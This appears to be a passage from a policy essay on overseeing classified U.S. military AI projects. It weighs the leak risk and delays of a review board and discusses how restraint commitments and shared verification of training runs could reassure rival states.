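More reviewers mean more people who could leak. If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, a program with 300 people has about a 26 percent chance of at least one leak that year, and adding 20 reviewers would raise it to about 27 percent. That increase is small, but a reviewer who sees many programs could reveal more than an engineer who sees one. Reviewers could lower the risk by reading files in the program's own secure rooms and by seeing the model's targets or missions only when they need them to answer a question.

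How much oversight delays a project depends mostly on whether the project must wait for the reviewers' decision. The nuclear board's advice does not by itself delay anything. If a binding board took 30 days at each of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints, it would add about four months to a model's development. That is too slow for a chatbot that Hegseth wants in use within 30 days of its release, but short compared with the years it takes to develop weapons. Congress could require binding review only for the largest models and for agents that can act on important networks. Inspectors could visit the other projects without pausing their work.

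A board would also need enough staff to review projects quickly and thoroughly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions bind civilian nuclear plants, has five commissioners and nearly 3,000 employees. Five AI experts with a small staff would either delay every project or approve models they had barely examined.

### Rivals who do not reciprocate

Some governments may fear American success in AI more than an American accident. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure a rival that expects it to get far more powerful AI first. Such a rival might attack beforehand if it thought its survival was at stake. They define restraint as a decision not to use such AI to threaten other countries' existence, even if that became easy, which does not require developing AI more slowly.

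The paper discusses two ways to make the promise believable. A government can send costly signals, such as a public commitment that would damage its reputation if it broke its word. It can also give what the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult or impossible. The paper's options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behavior and changing institutions, including special access programs.

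A commitment of the first kind works only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain. Patell and Guest argue that advanced AI makes this hard to achieve for two reasons. The gains from overwhelming power might outweigh any loss of reputation. Even if today's leaders are sincere, power may change their aims, or others may replace them. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

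The problem becomes easier if the rival is unsure. It would have to believe that AI can provide such power, that the United States is about to get it, and that Americans would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival gave each claim a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5 percent. Measures that lowered only the third chance to 20 percent would reduce the combined chance to 5 percent, which might be enough to prevent an attack.

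A cleared American board would do only a little to reassure other countries. Foreign officials could read the law that created it and see whether its seats were filled, but they could not read its secret findings and might assume that its members would put their own country first. Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project is more promising because its results could be shared. Its researchers would look for ways to detect large training runs remotely or from their energy use. They could work outside the secret project with less strict clearances, which would make it easier to include other countries. Nobody has yet shown, however, that such methods would catch a determined cheater.

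Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States by making war less likely, so its value does not depend on a rival making the same promise. The same is true of most safety reviews. If a reviewer keeps an unreliable agent off an American missile-warning network, Americans are safer whether or not China does the same. Reciprocity matters much more for a long halt to a whole program, and a domestic board cannot make a foreign government stop too.
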